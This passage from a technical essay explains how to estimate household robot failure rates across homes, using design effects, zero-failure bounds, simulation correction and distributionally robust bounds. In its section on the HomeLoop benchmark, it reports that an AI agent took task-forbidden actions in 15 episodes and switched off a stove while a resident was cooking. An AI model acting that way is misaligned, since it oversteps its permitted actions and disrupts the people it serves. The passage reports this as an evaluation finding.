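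Freezing helps only if the robot notices the child, and nearly all the mowers had to touch a hedgehog to detect it. Freezing also doesn't protect a child who pulls down the pan that the frozen arm is holding. How much working time the rule takes up depends on how bad the worst plausible behaviour is. If the tester assumes that a toddler may run at the arm from across the room, the robot has to stop whenever one is in the kitchen. If that were 40% of its working hours, it would lose 292 hours a year, and many families would look for a way to switch the rule off. Even the modest version of the rule fails for cats, because a cat can jump onto the worktop from well outside the arm's reach.

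Somebody also has to decide what is plausible, and practical limits influence that decision. Rasmussen and colleagues left the curled-up poses out of their proposed test partly because a rigid dummy could not imitate them. Even with dead animals, they could not reproduce the most common pose of live ones, with the head tucked in. A behaviour model has to give such poses some probability, even a rough one, which readers can then dispute.

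Explicit models are also better for everyday failures. If the tester assumes the worst plausible case, somebody always bumps the robot's arm and every policy spills, so the tester can't tell which one to buy. A model of who is in the kitchen and how often they get in the way can show differences between the policies, and small errors in it matter less when the result is a wet floor. For a toddler's hand in the gripper, the worst-case rule is the safer choice until someone has measured s and g.

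## Measuring how failure rates differ between households

A 1% failure rate across real homes could mean that a robot fails in about one episode in 100 in every home, or that it fails every time in one home in 100, where its gripper can't hold the drawer handles, and never fails in the others. The maker needs a better policy in the first case, but in the second it could start by asking buyers what kind of drawer handles they have.

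If the robot fails in 1% of episodes in every home, a test of 100 episodes in each of 30 randomly chosen homes would produce about 30 failures. If it instead always fails in one home in 100 and never fails in the others, there is a 74% chance that the test includes no bad home and records no failures. A tester who treated those 3,000 episodes as independent trials would then report, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1%, when the real average is 1%.

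Suppose a test draws 30 homes at random and runs 100 episodes in each. Treating the 3,000 episodes as independent samples would be a mistake, because everything that stays the same within a home, such as its drawers, lighting and residents' habits, affects all 100 of its episodes.

### A rate for each home

Statisticians describe this with a two-level model. Each home h has its own failure rate θ_h, the household-level rate, drawn from a distribution G over all homes. The number of failures k_h in m episodes then depends on that rate:

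$$\theta_h \sim G, \qquad k_h \mid \theta_h \sim \text{Binomial}(m, \theta_h)$$

The mean of G, written μ, is the average failure rate over homes. The spread of G is usually expressed as the within-home correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta_h)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

which is 0 if every home has the same rate and 1 if the robot always fails in some homes and never in the rest. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same home.

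When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 makes failure rates very unequal between homes. If the average rate is 1% and household rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, about two thirds of homes have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 episodes, and about 6% have a rate above 1 in 20.

Robot researchers already use this kind of model for other purposes. *RoboArena* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard of real-robot tests, gives each policy an overall ability and an offset for each group of trials of similar difficulty. Its model has to infer which group a trial belongs to, whereas a household tester knows which home each episode took place in.

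### What 3,000 episodes are worth

The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Hm}{D}$$

Here H is the number of homes, m is the number of episodes in each, and N_eff is the number of episodes in separate homes that would give the same precision. With 30 homes, 100 episodes each and a correlation of 0.1, D is 10.9, so the 3,000 episodes give an N_eff of about 275.

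| Homes | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Thirty homes give an effective sample size of at most H/ρ, or 300 episodes, no matter how many episodes the tester runs in each. Importance sampling inside each home doesn't raise this limit, because it only reduces the number of episodes needed to measure that home's failure rate. The tester could also oversample risky homes and weight them down afterwards, but would need to know how common such homes are.

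The last row gives the most precise average but no information about the spread. With one episode per home, a 1% failure rate in every home produces the same data as certain failure in one home in 100. To measure both the average and the spread, a tester needs many homes and at least a few episodes in each.

The episodes in a home may also affect one another, since a robot that puts a pan in the wrong cupboard makes its next task harder. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks without resets, has the same problem with jobs that start from the state the previous job left. It recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit, or accounting for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that the standard corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs, which could also apply to a sample of only thirty homes.

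### When nothing goes wrong in thirty homes

Suppose some condition makes the robot fail, and it appears in none of H randomly chosen homes. If a share s of all homes had the condition, the chance of missing it every time would be (1−s)^H. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the test leaves plausible:

$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/H}$$

For 30 homes this is about 9.5%, by the same calculation used for protruding pan handles in the 30 LIVIN homes. Getting it below 1% takes 299 homes, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

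The formula assumes that the tester will notice the condition in any home that has it. If the robot fails in only 1% of episodes in the affected homes, a tester who runs 100 episodes in one of these homes will miss the problem 37% of the time, and the bound rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

This bound is a special case of a limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Roboticists have more recently adopted such methods to test whole policies. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a complete run of the robot, called a rollout, as one random draw. They use a finite number of runs to compute upper bounds on the probability of failure, on the average cost, and on the cost in the worst cases. The bounds need no assumption about the shape of the distribution and don't loosen as the robot or its simulator gets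 more complicated.

The bounds require the runs to be independent draws from a single distribution and the simulator to match the conditions the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues also work out how much the bounds' confidence level drops when the simulator doesn't match those conditions, and how to widen the bounds for a stated amount of mismatch.

A hundred episodes in one kitchen are not independent draws from the population of kitchens, so the simplest fix is to treat each home as one run. The tester records whether the robot failed at least once in its 100 episodes there, then applies the bound to homes. If the robot failed in 3 of 30 homes, then at 95% confidence it would fail at least once in 100 episodes in at most about 24% of all homes, however correlated the episodes within a home are.

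Vincent and colleagues stress that choosing between policies weakens the bound. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a policy, each of which fails in 9.5% of homes, and tests each in a different set of 30 homes. Any one version has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. To claim 95% confidence for whichever version has no failures, the developer has to raise the bound from 9.5% to about 16%.

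### Ten simulated homes

Few tests have run the same agent through enough homes to look for differences between them. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so in simulation. Its agent controls a robot along with a home's cameras, sensors and appliances, and has to handle 20 tasks, such as finding out why a smoke alarm is sounding. The researchers tried six AI models in one house they had designed by hand, then ran one of them, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more homes built from real Swiss floor plans.

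| Home | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| B | 8 of 19 | 42% |
| C | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| D | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| E | 4 of 17 | 24% |
| F | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| G | 9 of 17 | 53% |
| H | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| I | 10 of 19 | 53% |
| J | 7 of 19 | 37% |
| All | 73 of 174 | 42% |

The gap in pass rates between home E and homes C, G and I could be due to luck. If the agent had the same 42% chance of passing every task in every home, the best and worst of ten homes would typically differ by about 36 percentage points, and the observed gap is 30. The chi-squared statistic takes the squared difference between each home's passes and the number expected at 42%, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. It is about 5.7 here, and chance would give 9 on average. If the homes were equally hard, differences at least this large would appear about 77% of the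 time.

The check is rough because the tasks were not equally hard and each home had a different set of them. It also does not show that the homes are alike, since their true pass rates could vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and still produce a table like this one. ElMallah and colleagues ran each task once per home, with a single random seed, so failures caused by the home cannot be told apart from chance failures. Running each task several times in each home would help to distinguish them.

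The ten homes were not a random sample either. The researchers had built their collection of 2,100 homes by repeatedly picking floor plans that differed from those already chosen, which made the collection varied but distorted how often each kind of home appears. In the median home of that collection, the robot could attempt 15 of the 20 tasks. It could attempt 19 or 20 in each of the ten, so these homes probably suited it better than most. The researchers then dropped 17 combinations of home and task that a scripted agent with full knowledge of the simulation had not completed. Dropping them is fair to the AI model, but it excludes the largest effect a home can have, which is to make a task impossible.

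HomeLoop gives much better evidence that results from one house can be misleading. On the same mix of tasks, Gemma's pass rate would have been 60% in the hand-designed house, compared with 42% in the ten others. Gemma never took an action that a task forbade in the hand-designed house, but it did so in 15 episodes in the others, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes that included that task.

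### Robots in real homes

Tests in real homes cover even fewer homes. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy in three homes that were not in its training data. The tasks were putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and each result is an average over ten trials. If every task ran in every home, that makes 90 trials, which would give about as much information as 23 independent trials at a within-home correlation of 0.1.

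The paper gives one criterion for choosing the test homes, that the policy had not seen them before. This suits the researchers' question of whether the policy could work in an unfamiliar home at all. They scored the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50%, and you can't calculate a failure rate from an average of such scores. They made most comparisons between policies in mock rooms.

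Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025) says that the robot does not always succeed on the first attempt. According to the paper, some environments are persistently difficult, for example because the drawer handles are unfamiliar or the cabinets are physically hard for the robot to open. A family with such a cabinet will see the same failure every day, and nobody can estimate from three homes how many families have one.

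*MolmoB0T* (2026) reports tests in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, with three trials per task. In the workroom, where each policy got 30 trials, success rates ranged from 3% for a version of π0 to 90% for the paper's own policy, with a version of π0.5 at 27%. The objects changed along with the rooms, so a difference in success between two rooms can't be attributed to the rooms themselves.

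In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a man with limited mobility used a four-legged robot at home to fetch a drink, heat food in a microwave and plug in his wheelchair. Most of the tasks did not work at first, and he had a little time to get used to the objects in each one. A study like this can show whether a robot is useful to one person and what limits its usefulness.

| Test | Places | Share of all such places that could have a problem seen in none of them |
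|---|---|---|
| *π0.5* | 3 homes | 63% |
| *MolmoB0T* | 4 rooms | 53% |
| *Beyond Cybathlon* | 1 home | 95% |

The last column uses the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, which is optimistic because it assumes the homes were chosen at random. The homes researchers can get into belong to colleagues, volunteers or landlords, and may differ from other homes in the same ways the recorded homes do.

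Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that a later Physical Intelligence policy follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. For measuring failure rates, the useful result would be a table like HomeLoop's, with one row per home.

Developers who only want to compare policies can run them all in the same few homes, as they do in simulation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes how RoboArena does this with real robots. The evaluator picks an environment at random, runs every policy in it once, and moves on to the next.

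### Adding simulated homes to real ones

Since real homes are expensive, a tester might simulate many more and use the real ones to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version of this SureSim. They tested it on objects for a robot arm to pick up, but the steps carry over to homes:

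1. Draw n + N homes at random from the homes of interest, and build a simulated copy of each.
2. Run the policy in all of the copies.
3. Pick n of the homes at random and run the policy in those for real.
4. Average the difference between the real and simulated results in those n homes, and add it to the simulated average over all n + N.

With r_i for the real failure rate in home i and s_i for the simulated one,

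$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - s_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}s_i$$

Suppose a tester has simulated copies of 1,000 homes and visits 30 of the real ones. The policy fails in 12% of real episodes in those 30 homes and in 8% of simulated ones, so the simulator underestimates the failure rate there by 4 points. If the policy fails in 6% of simulated episodes across all 1,000 homes, adding the 4 points gives an estimated real failure rate of 10%. The estimate is below 12% because the simulated failure rate was higher in the 30 homes than in all 1,000, and the tester can make this correction without visiting the other 970.

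The interval around the estimate is valid for a finite number of trials and requires only that the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1. It narrows as the tester adds simulated homes, but only to a width set by how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies among the n real homes. If the simulator doesn't predict which homes are hard, these differences vary at least as much as the real scores do, and the simulated runs don't make the estimate more precise.

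Badithela and colleagues found that adding simulated tests reduced the hardware testing they needed in some cases but not in others. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and over 2,100 simulated ones. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, they averaged results from five starting positions into one score per object. This made the object the sampling unit, as the home should be when comparing households. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects, adding 700 simulated ones reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Achieving the same reduction with hardware alone would have taken over 25% more testing. For a version of π0, the saving was just over 20% when the correlation was 0.59. On an easier set of positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and there was no saving.

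The guarantee holds only if all n + N environments are independent random draws from the distribution that the estimate is meant to describe. In the experiments, the 120 toys stand in for the real distribution of objects, and the additional simulated objects come from a separate library, filtered to resemble the toys. The researchers say that no large enough collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

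The extra homes have to be copies of real, randomly chosen ones, so a tester would still need scans of 970 homes, though not a robot in each. Visiting 30 volunteers and filling in the rest with generated houses could bias the estimate. If the policy failed in only 3% of simulated episodes in the generated houses because they were emptier than real homes, the estimate in the example would drop from 10% to about 7%. The interval would move down with it and get no wider to reflect the error.

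### Estimating the rate in one home

A buyer cares about one kitchen, and a short trial there says little by itself. A robot that gets through 20 tasks on its first day without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The maker can do better by combining the trial with results from other homes. If the household-level rates follow a beta distribution, the estimate for a home with k failures in n episodes is

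$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mu c + k}{c + n}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The data from other homes count as much as c episodes in the buyer's own home. With a within-home correlation of 0.1, c is 9, so the buyer's own trial outweighs the data from other homes after nine tasks. With a correlation of 0.001, c is 999, and the trial hardly matters. The table assumes an average failure rate of 1% over all homes.

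| Trial in the buyer's home | Trial alone | Estimate if ρ = 0.1 | Estimate if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes, no failures | 0% | 0.3% | 0.98% |
| 20 episodes, 1 failure | 5% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 140 episodes, no failures | 0% | 0.06% | 0.88% |
| 140 episodes, 5 failures | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

A dropped sock on the robot's first day is a bad sign only if failure rates differ a lot between homes. In HomeLoop, home E's measured pass rate is 24%, but the best estimate of its true rate would be 42% if the homes are really alike, and about 34% if their pass rates vary by 10 points. So the maker should publish the correlation between failures in the same home as well as the average failure rate. Estimating that correlation takes many homes. At an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, only about six of 30 homes would show any failure in 100 episodes each, and the estimated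 spread would depend on those six.

Robot testing already uses this arithmetic. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a simulated benchmark, reports success rates for tasks, not homes, with intervals from the same family of beta distributions. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) presents a method that also learns which tasks resemble one another, since a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. A maker could similarly learn which homes resemble one another. If the robot has struggled with recessed drawer handles in ten kitchens, a photograph of the buyer's drawers gives the maker more information than the average over all homes, and the buyer can send it before the robot arrives.

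A trial is most useful for finding failures that happen often in a few homes. If one home in 100 has a 5% failure rate per task and the others have none, a week-long trial with 20 tasks a day would have a more than 99% chance of showing at least one failure in the bad home. If every home has a one-in-a-million chance of a scald on each task, nearly every buyer will see a week without one, which is almost no evidence about the risk of scalds.

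## Bounding the failure rate when the distribution is uncertain

A tester who cannot measure how often each situation occurs can still work out how much the failure rate would change if the assumed frequencies were wrong. The cheapest check needs no new robot runs. The tester draws up several candidate base distributions, perhaps one from scanned homes, one from a generator and one from an expert's guesses, and reweights the same test results under each. For candidate p_j,

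$$\hat P_j(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i$$

where q is the proposal distribution and f_i is 1 if run i failed. The tester then reports the lowest and highest of these estimates instead of a single rate.

Suppose a tester has run a hob-wiping policy 2,000 times: 1,000 times with the pan handle turned inward, 990 times with the handle over the edge, and 10 times with the handle over the edge and a person reaching across. The policy spilled the pan 0, 10 and 2 times, respectively. The table shows these results reweighted for four invented kitchens.

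| Kitchen | Handle over the edge, nobody reaching | Person reaching across | Spills per 10,000 episodes | Effective number of spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful cook | 0.98% | 0.02% | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Average | 5% | 0.1% | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Untidy | 25% | 0.5% | 35 | 10.9 |
| Two cooks | 20% | 10% | 220 | 2.4 |

The last column is the effective sample size of the 12 spills. It falls from 11 to 2.4, which indicates that the method has failed for the fourth kitchen. That kitchen's estimate depends almost entirely on 2 spills in 10 attempts, which are compatible with a conditional failure rate from 2.5% to 56%. The tester needs more runs with a person reaching across before quoting a failure rate for two cooks.

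The effective sample size misses other problems. The policy never spilled a pan with the handle turned inward, but 1,000 clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 0.3% there, at 95% confidence. That could add as many as 30 spills per 10,000 episodes for the careful cook, about twenty times the estimate in the table. The effective sample size also doesn't reflect situations that the tester never staged. If a candidate gives 5% of its probability to a pan boiling over, and no run included one, the weights of all 2,000 runs will average about 0.95 instead of 1, so testers should also check the average weight.

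Dietrich and colleagues cap the weights with a defensive mixture, but the cap holds only for the distribution included in the mixture. A tester who plans to compare several candidate distributions can draw a tenth of the runs from each, so that no weight under any of them exceeds 10.

### How precisely the frequencies have to be known

The range covers only the candidates on the list. If none of them includes a toddler, neither does the range. To cover distributions that nobody has listed, the tester can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions:

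$$\text{TV}(p,p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-p'(x)|$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ can give to the same event. Since a conditional failure rate lies between 0 and 1, the failure rates under the two distributions can't differ by more than this distance:

$$|P_p(F)-P_{p'}(F)| \le \text{TV}(p,p')$$

The difference reaches the limit if the policy always fails in the situations that p′ makes more common and never fails in the others. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives a tighter limit by multiplying the distance by the gap between the highest and lowest values of the quantity being averaged. The careful cook's kitchen and the two cooks' kitchen are 0.29 apart, and the policy's observed failure rates run from 0 to 20%, so the tighter limit is about 0.058. The actual difference is about 0.022.

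To certify a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 this way, a maker would have to know the base distribution to within 0.00001 in total variation, even if the policy never failed under it. Estimating just the share of protruding handles with a standard error that small would take about 475 million kitchens if the share is 5%. Showing that some unforeseen situation occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 kitchens takes about 300,000 randomly chosen kitchens without it. Running the robot once in each of those kitchens without a failure would establish the same failure rate directly. Importance sampling replaces robot runs with knowledge of frequencies, but at this precision, learning the frequencies takes at least as many kitchens as testing the robot directly.

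### The worst case over a set of distributions

A tester can avoid listing candidate distributions by defining an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution close enough to the base distribution, and computing the highest failure rate that any of them gives. Statisticians call this a distributionally robust estimate. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with the recorded lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries. Very few of the batteries failed unusually early or late, so a curve fitted to all of them gives little information about early failures.

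The answer depends on how the tester measures closeness. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

which is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as they move apart. The ambiguity set then contains every Q whose divergence from the base distribution P is at most some radius r.

For a single event such as a failure, the worst case has a simple form. Let γ be the failure rate under P, and γ* a higher rate under Q. Of all the distributions that give the rate γ*, the closest to P multiplies the probability of every failing situation by the same factor, γ*/γ, and that of every other situation by (1−γ*)/(1−γ). Any other way of raising the rate to γ* increases the divergence. Substituting these factors into the definition gives

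$$D = \gamma^*\ln\frac{\gamma^*}{\gamma} + (1-\gamma^*)\ln\frac{1-\gamma^*}{1-\gamma}$$

and the worst-case failure rate is the γ* at which D equals r. If a policy sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds in the same situation, the true worst case is no higher than this.

In the example of the mug beside the sink, whose sideways offset follows a normal curve, the base rate was 3.2 in 100,000. With a radius of 0.01, γ* is 0.00285, since the first term is then 0.0128 and the second −0.0028, which add up to 0.0100. The worst-case failure rate is therefore about 2.9 in 1,000, or about 90 times the base rate.

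A normal curve with a spread of 2.2 cm instead of 2 cm also lies about 0.01 from the base distribution, but it gives a failure rate of only 14 in 100,000. The worst distribution in the set, which is not a normal curve, leaves nearly every mug where the base distribution puts it and moves about 1 in 350 past the 8 cm mark, where the policy fails.

A Kullback–Leibler set can't contain any distribution that gives probability to situations that have zero probability under the base distribution. This is a serious drawback when the base distribution is a list of recorded scenes. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, as it is for positions on a worktop, such a set contains it with probability zero, whatever the set's radius.

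The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far objects would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Convex Rare-Event Sets* (Ahn and Zheng, 2023) uses the result that the worst-case failure rate equals the base probability of an enlarged failure region, which includes every situation within a distance of a failure determined by the radius. If the set allows mugs to move by 0.1 mm on average, the enlarged region starts at 5.2 cm instead of 8 cm, and the worst-case rate is 4.6 in 1,000. Such a small average is enough because only the few mugs nearest to a failure have to move, each by a couple of centimetres.

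A third approach uses only facts the tester is sure of. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) derives the highest and lowest failure probabilities compatible with stated information, such as a mean and a range. If the tester knows that the mug's offset has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm, but not the shape of the distribution, the highest possible failure rate is 1 in 17. The rate is that high when 1 mug in 17 stands 8 cm to the right of its usual spot and all the others stand half a centimetre to the left. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) extends the method to facts about part of the range. If a survey showed that 1% of mugs stand more than 6 cm to the right, the failure rate could be at most 1%.

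| What the tester allows for the mug | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| Only the base distribution | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence up to 0.01 | 2.9 in 1,000 |
| Mugs moved by 0.1 mm on average | 4.6 in 1,000 |
| Mugs moved by 1 mm on average | 2.9 in 100 |
| Any shape with the same mean and standard deviation | 5.9 in 100 |

### Who can justify a radius

How much these worst cases can be trusted depends on how well the choice of radius is justified. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call choosing a plausible radius one of the biggest challenges in using such methods. Ahn and Zheng leave the choice out of their paper because it depends on the problem.

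The radius can be chosen to cover sampling error. If a base distribution sorts kitchens into ten kinds and its frequencies come from n randomly chosen homes, a radius of about 8.5/n covers the true frequencies with roughly 95% confidence. A radius of 0.01 requires about 850 homes. With 30 homes, as in the LIVIN scans, the radius would be 0.28, and the worst-case rate in the mug example would rise to 4.5 in 100. This radius does not account for the habits of households that refused to take part.

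Someone who has recorded two groups of homes can use the divergence between them as a guide to how far a third group might differ. In the earlier invented example, handles stuck out over the edge 4% of the time in houses and 10% of the time in flats. The divergence between those frequencies alone is 0.034, so a radius of 0.01 around the houses would not cover the flats. The divergence can be much larger for generated homes. If object density followed the two normal curves assumed earlier for ProcTHOR and LIVIN, the divergence between them would be about 11.5, and any radius above 10.4 allows the mug policy to fail every time.

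The radius must also be tiny for the method to support the claims needed for household safety. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports that requiring a failure rate to stay below a limit throughout a Kullback–Leibler set is the same as requiring it to stay below a stricter limit under the base distribution. With a radius of 0.01, a maker must show a base rate below about 1.7 in 100 million to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the base rate would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁸, which no test could establish.

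Namkoong and colleagues avoid choosing a radius by starting from the failure rate that would be unacceptable. They define a system's stability as the smallest divergence that raises its failure rate to that limit. For the mug policy and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the stability is about 0.000047. That number is hard to interpret, but the limit can also be expressed as a spread in centimetres. If the offsets stay normally distributed, the failure rate reaches 1 in 10,000 when their spread reaches 2.15 cm. Measuring several hundred mugs could show whether the real spread is below that, but not whether the offsets are normally distributed.

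A break-even figure like this also depends on which changes the tester allows. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) separates changes in how often familiar cases occur from changes to the cases themselves, and penalizes each separately. In a kitchen, cooks might leave pan handles sticking out more often, or buy pans with longer handles. Reweighting recorded tests can account for handles sticking out more often, but longer handles need new tests.

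### Covering the uncertainty with extra tests

Engineers who test nuclear protection systems face a similar problem, because some of the events that should shut down a reactor are very rare. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, sort these events into classes and calculate a bound for tests without any failures. If class i makes up a share p_i of real use and passes n_i tests, then with confidence 1−β,

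$$P(F) \lesssim \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

The class with the fewest tests relative to its share of real use sets the bound on the failure rate. In one worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes, with only 6 tests in the rarest class. If real use has the same mix of classes as the tests, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. Running 300 more tests in that class lowers the bound to 2.2 in 1,000, and running 300 more in every class returns it to about 1 in 1,000.

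A household tester could go further and assume nothing about how common the classes are. With 50 classes of kitchen situation and 3,000 tests without a failure in each, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for any mix of the 50. These 150,000 tests are practical in simulation. But if a class is as broad as "pan on the hob", the tester would again need to know how often handles stick out. The 50 classes must also cover every kitchen situation the robot could meet, and a class in which the policy sometimes fails, such as a person reaching across the hob, can't meet the no-failure condition.

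### Searching for the worst and for the likely

If the ambiguity set contains every possible distribution, the worst-case failure rate is the highest failure rate in any single situation, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on that situation. In a home this is nearly always 100%, since somebody can always knock a pan into the robot's path. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that failures can almost always be reached, such as when an oncoming car swerves into one's lane at the last moment.

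Lee and colleagues' method searches for the most likely path to a failure. At each step of a simulation, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as the movements of another aircraft, to reach a failure through the most probable sequence of events under a model of the environment. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close.

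Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that looking only for the worst or the likeliest failure gives an incomplete picture. They draw many failures at random, with probabilities

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-[J^*-J(x)]_+}$$

where J(x) is the cost of what happens in situation x and J* is the cost that counts as a failure. The brackets stand for a smooth function that reduces the probability of a situation the further it falls short of a failure. RADIUM then adjusts the policy to cope with the failures it has found and draws new ones, because the old list no longer describes the new policy. Compared with methods that search for the worst case, it found a more varied set of failures. In experiments on real robots, the repaired policies were up to five times more robust.

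The three approaches give different answers for the original hob example. In that example, the policy spills the pan once in 10,000 episodes when the handle is turned inward, once in 100 when it is over the edge, and once in 5 when a person is also reaching across.

| Search | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Worst case | A person reaching across, where 1 episode in 5 ends in a spill |
| Most likely failure | The handle over the edge with nobody reaching |
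| Likelihood-weighted sample | Of 100 spills, about 12 with the handle inward, 63 with it over the edge and 25 with a person reaching |

None of these is a failure rate. The last two also depend on the base distribution, so for the two cooks' kitchen the most likely failure would involve a person reaching across, as would about 91 of the 100 sampled spills. Wrong frequencies matter less here than in a failure rate. They may lead the developer to repair failures in the wrong order, but every reported spill is still something the policy does.

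A search can also supply the proposal for importance sampling. In their NASA poster *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino prefer this to having experts choose the dangerous scenarios, which they say introduces bias.

A likelihood-weighted sample also helps a tester judge whether the Kullback–Leibler bound is realistic. The worst distribution in that set multiplies the probability of every failing situation by the same factor, so its failures occur in the same proportions as in the sample. If the factor is ninety, the tester can show the sampled scenes to people who know kitchens and ask whether those scenes could really be ninety times as common as assumed.

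### Leaving the frequencies to the reader

A tester can also publish the conditional failure rates and let others supply the frequencies. Software engineers have long separated the two, and they call the frequencies an operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) averages an image classifier's errors over such a profile.

For robot arms, Kim comes closest to this. Kim contrasts the method with earlier searches for the worst case, and aims to map the whole boundary between success and failure in terms of friction, mass and other settings. Readers with different objects can put their own friction and mass into the fitted formula. For a household robot, the equivalent would be a table listing the numbers of runs and failures in each situation. In the hob test, the rows would be 0 failures in 1,000 runs, 10 in 990 and 2 in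 10. A family in which two people cook would see that the row most relevant to them is based on only ten runs.

Each row has to describe something a reader can observe, such as "handle over the edge" rather than "high visual uncertainty". The frequencies must also be for combinations of conditions, and each extra condition multiplies the number of rows until most have no runs.

Readers who can't give exact frequencies can use intervals, such as the 2% to 27% estimated from 30 kitchens for protruding handles. If a person also reaches across in at most 1% of episodes, the conditional rates in the original hob example give a failure rate between 3 and 48 spills per 10,000 episodes. To get the upper end, the reader assigns the most dangerous situations as much probability as their intervals allow.

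Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this approach to software in which three language models read the same chemical safety page and vote on which hazard statements it lists. They separate pages with one hazard statement from pages with several, and assume that 20% of real inputs have only one. For each model and kind of page, they calculate the range of failure probabilities that follows from a family of prior assumptions. The calculated failure rate was between 0.05% and 3.6% for the best model alone and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the vote, so adding two weaker models did not clearly help.

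These intervals are too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 267 test runs covered only nine substances. Counting every episode in a home as independent would be the same mistake. When they treated each substance as one test, the intervals widened to between 0.4% and 34% for the best model and between 4.8% and 41% for the vote, and they could no longer tell which was better. Uncertainty about the mix of pages mattered less. When they let the share of one-statement pages vary between 5% and 35%, the width of the vote's original interval grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

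### Comparing policies over the whole set

A tester can sometimes rank two policies even when their failure-rate intervals overlap, because both would face the same kitchens. Hob-wiping policies A and B swap order when the handle is over the edge in about 2.6% of episodes. If that share is only known to be between 5% and 50%, A's rate is between 11 and 100 spills per 10,000 episodes, and B's is between 7 and 28. The intervals overlap, but B is better at every share in that range. To rank the policies, a tester should therefore calculate the difference between their rates under each distribution in the set and check whether its sign ever changes.

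*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value, which suits this comparison. The s-value is e to the power of −D, where D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that would flip the sign of an estimate, so a value near 1 means that a small shift is enough. Here the estimate is the difference between A and B. If the handle is over the edge 5% of the time in the base distribution, D is 0.0073 and the s-value is 0.993, so a small shift could reverse B's advantage. If the base share is 50%, D is 0.57 and the s-value is 0.56, so reversing it would take a much larger shift.

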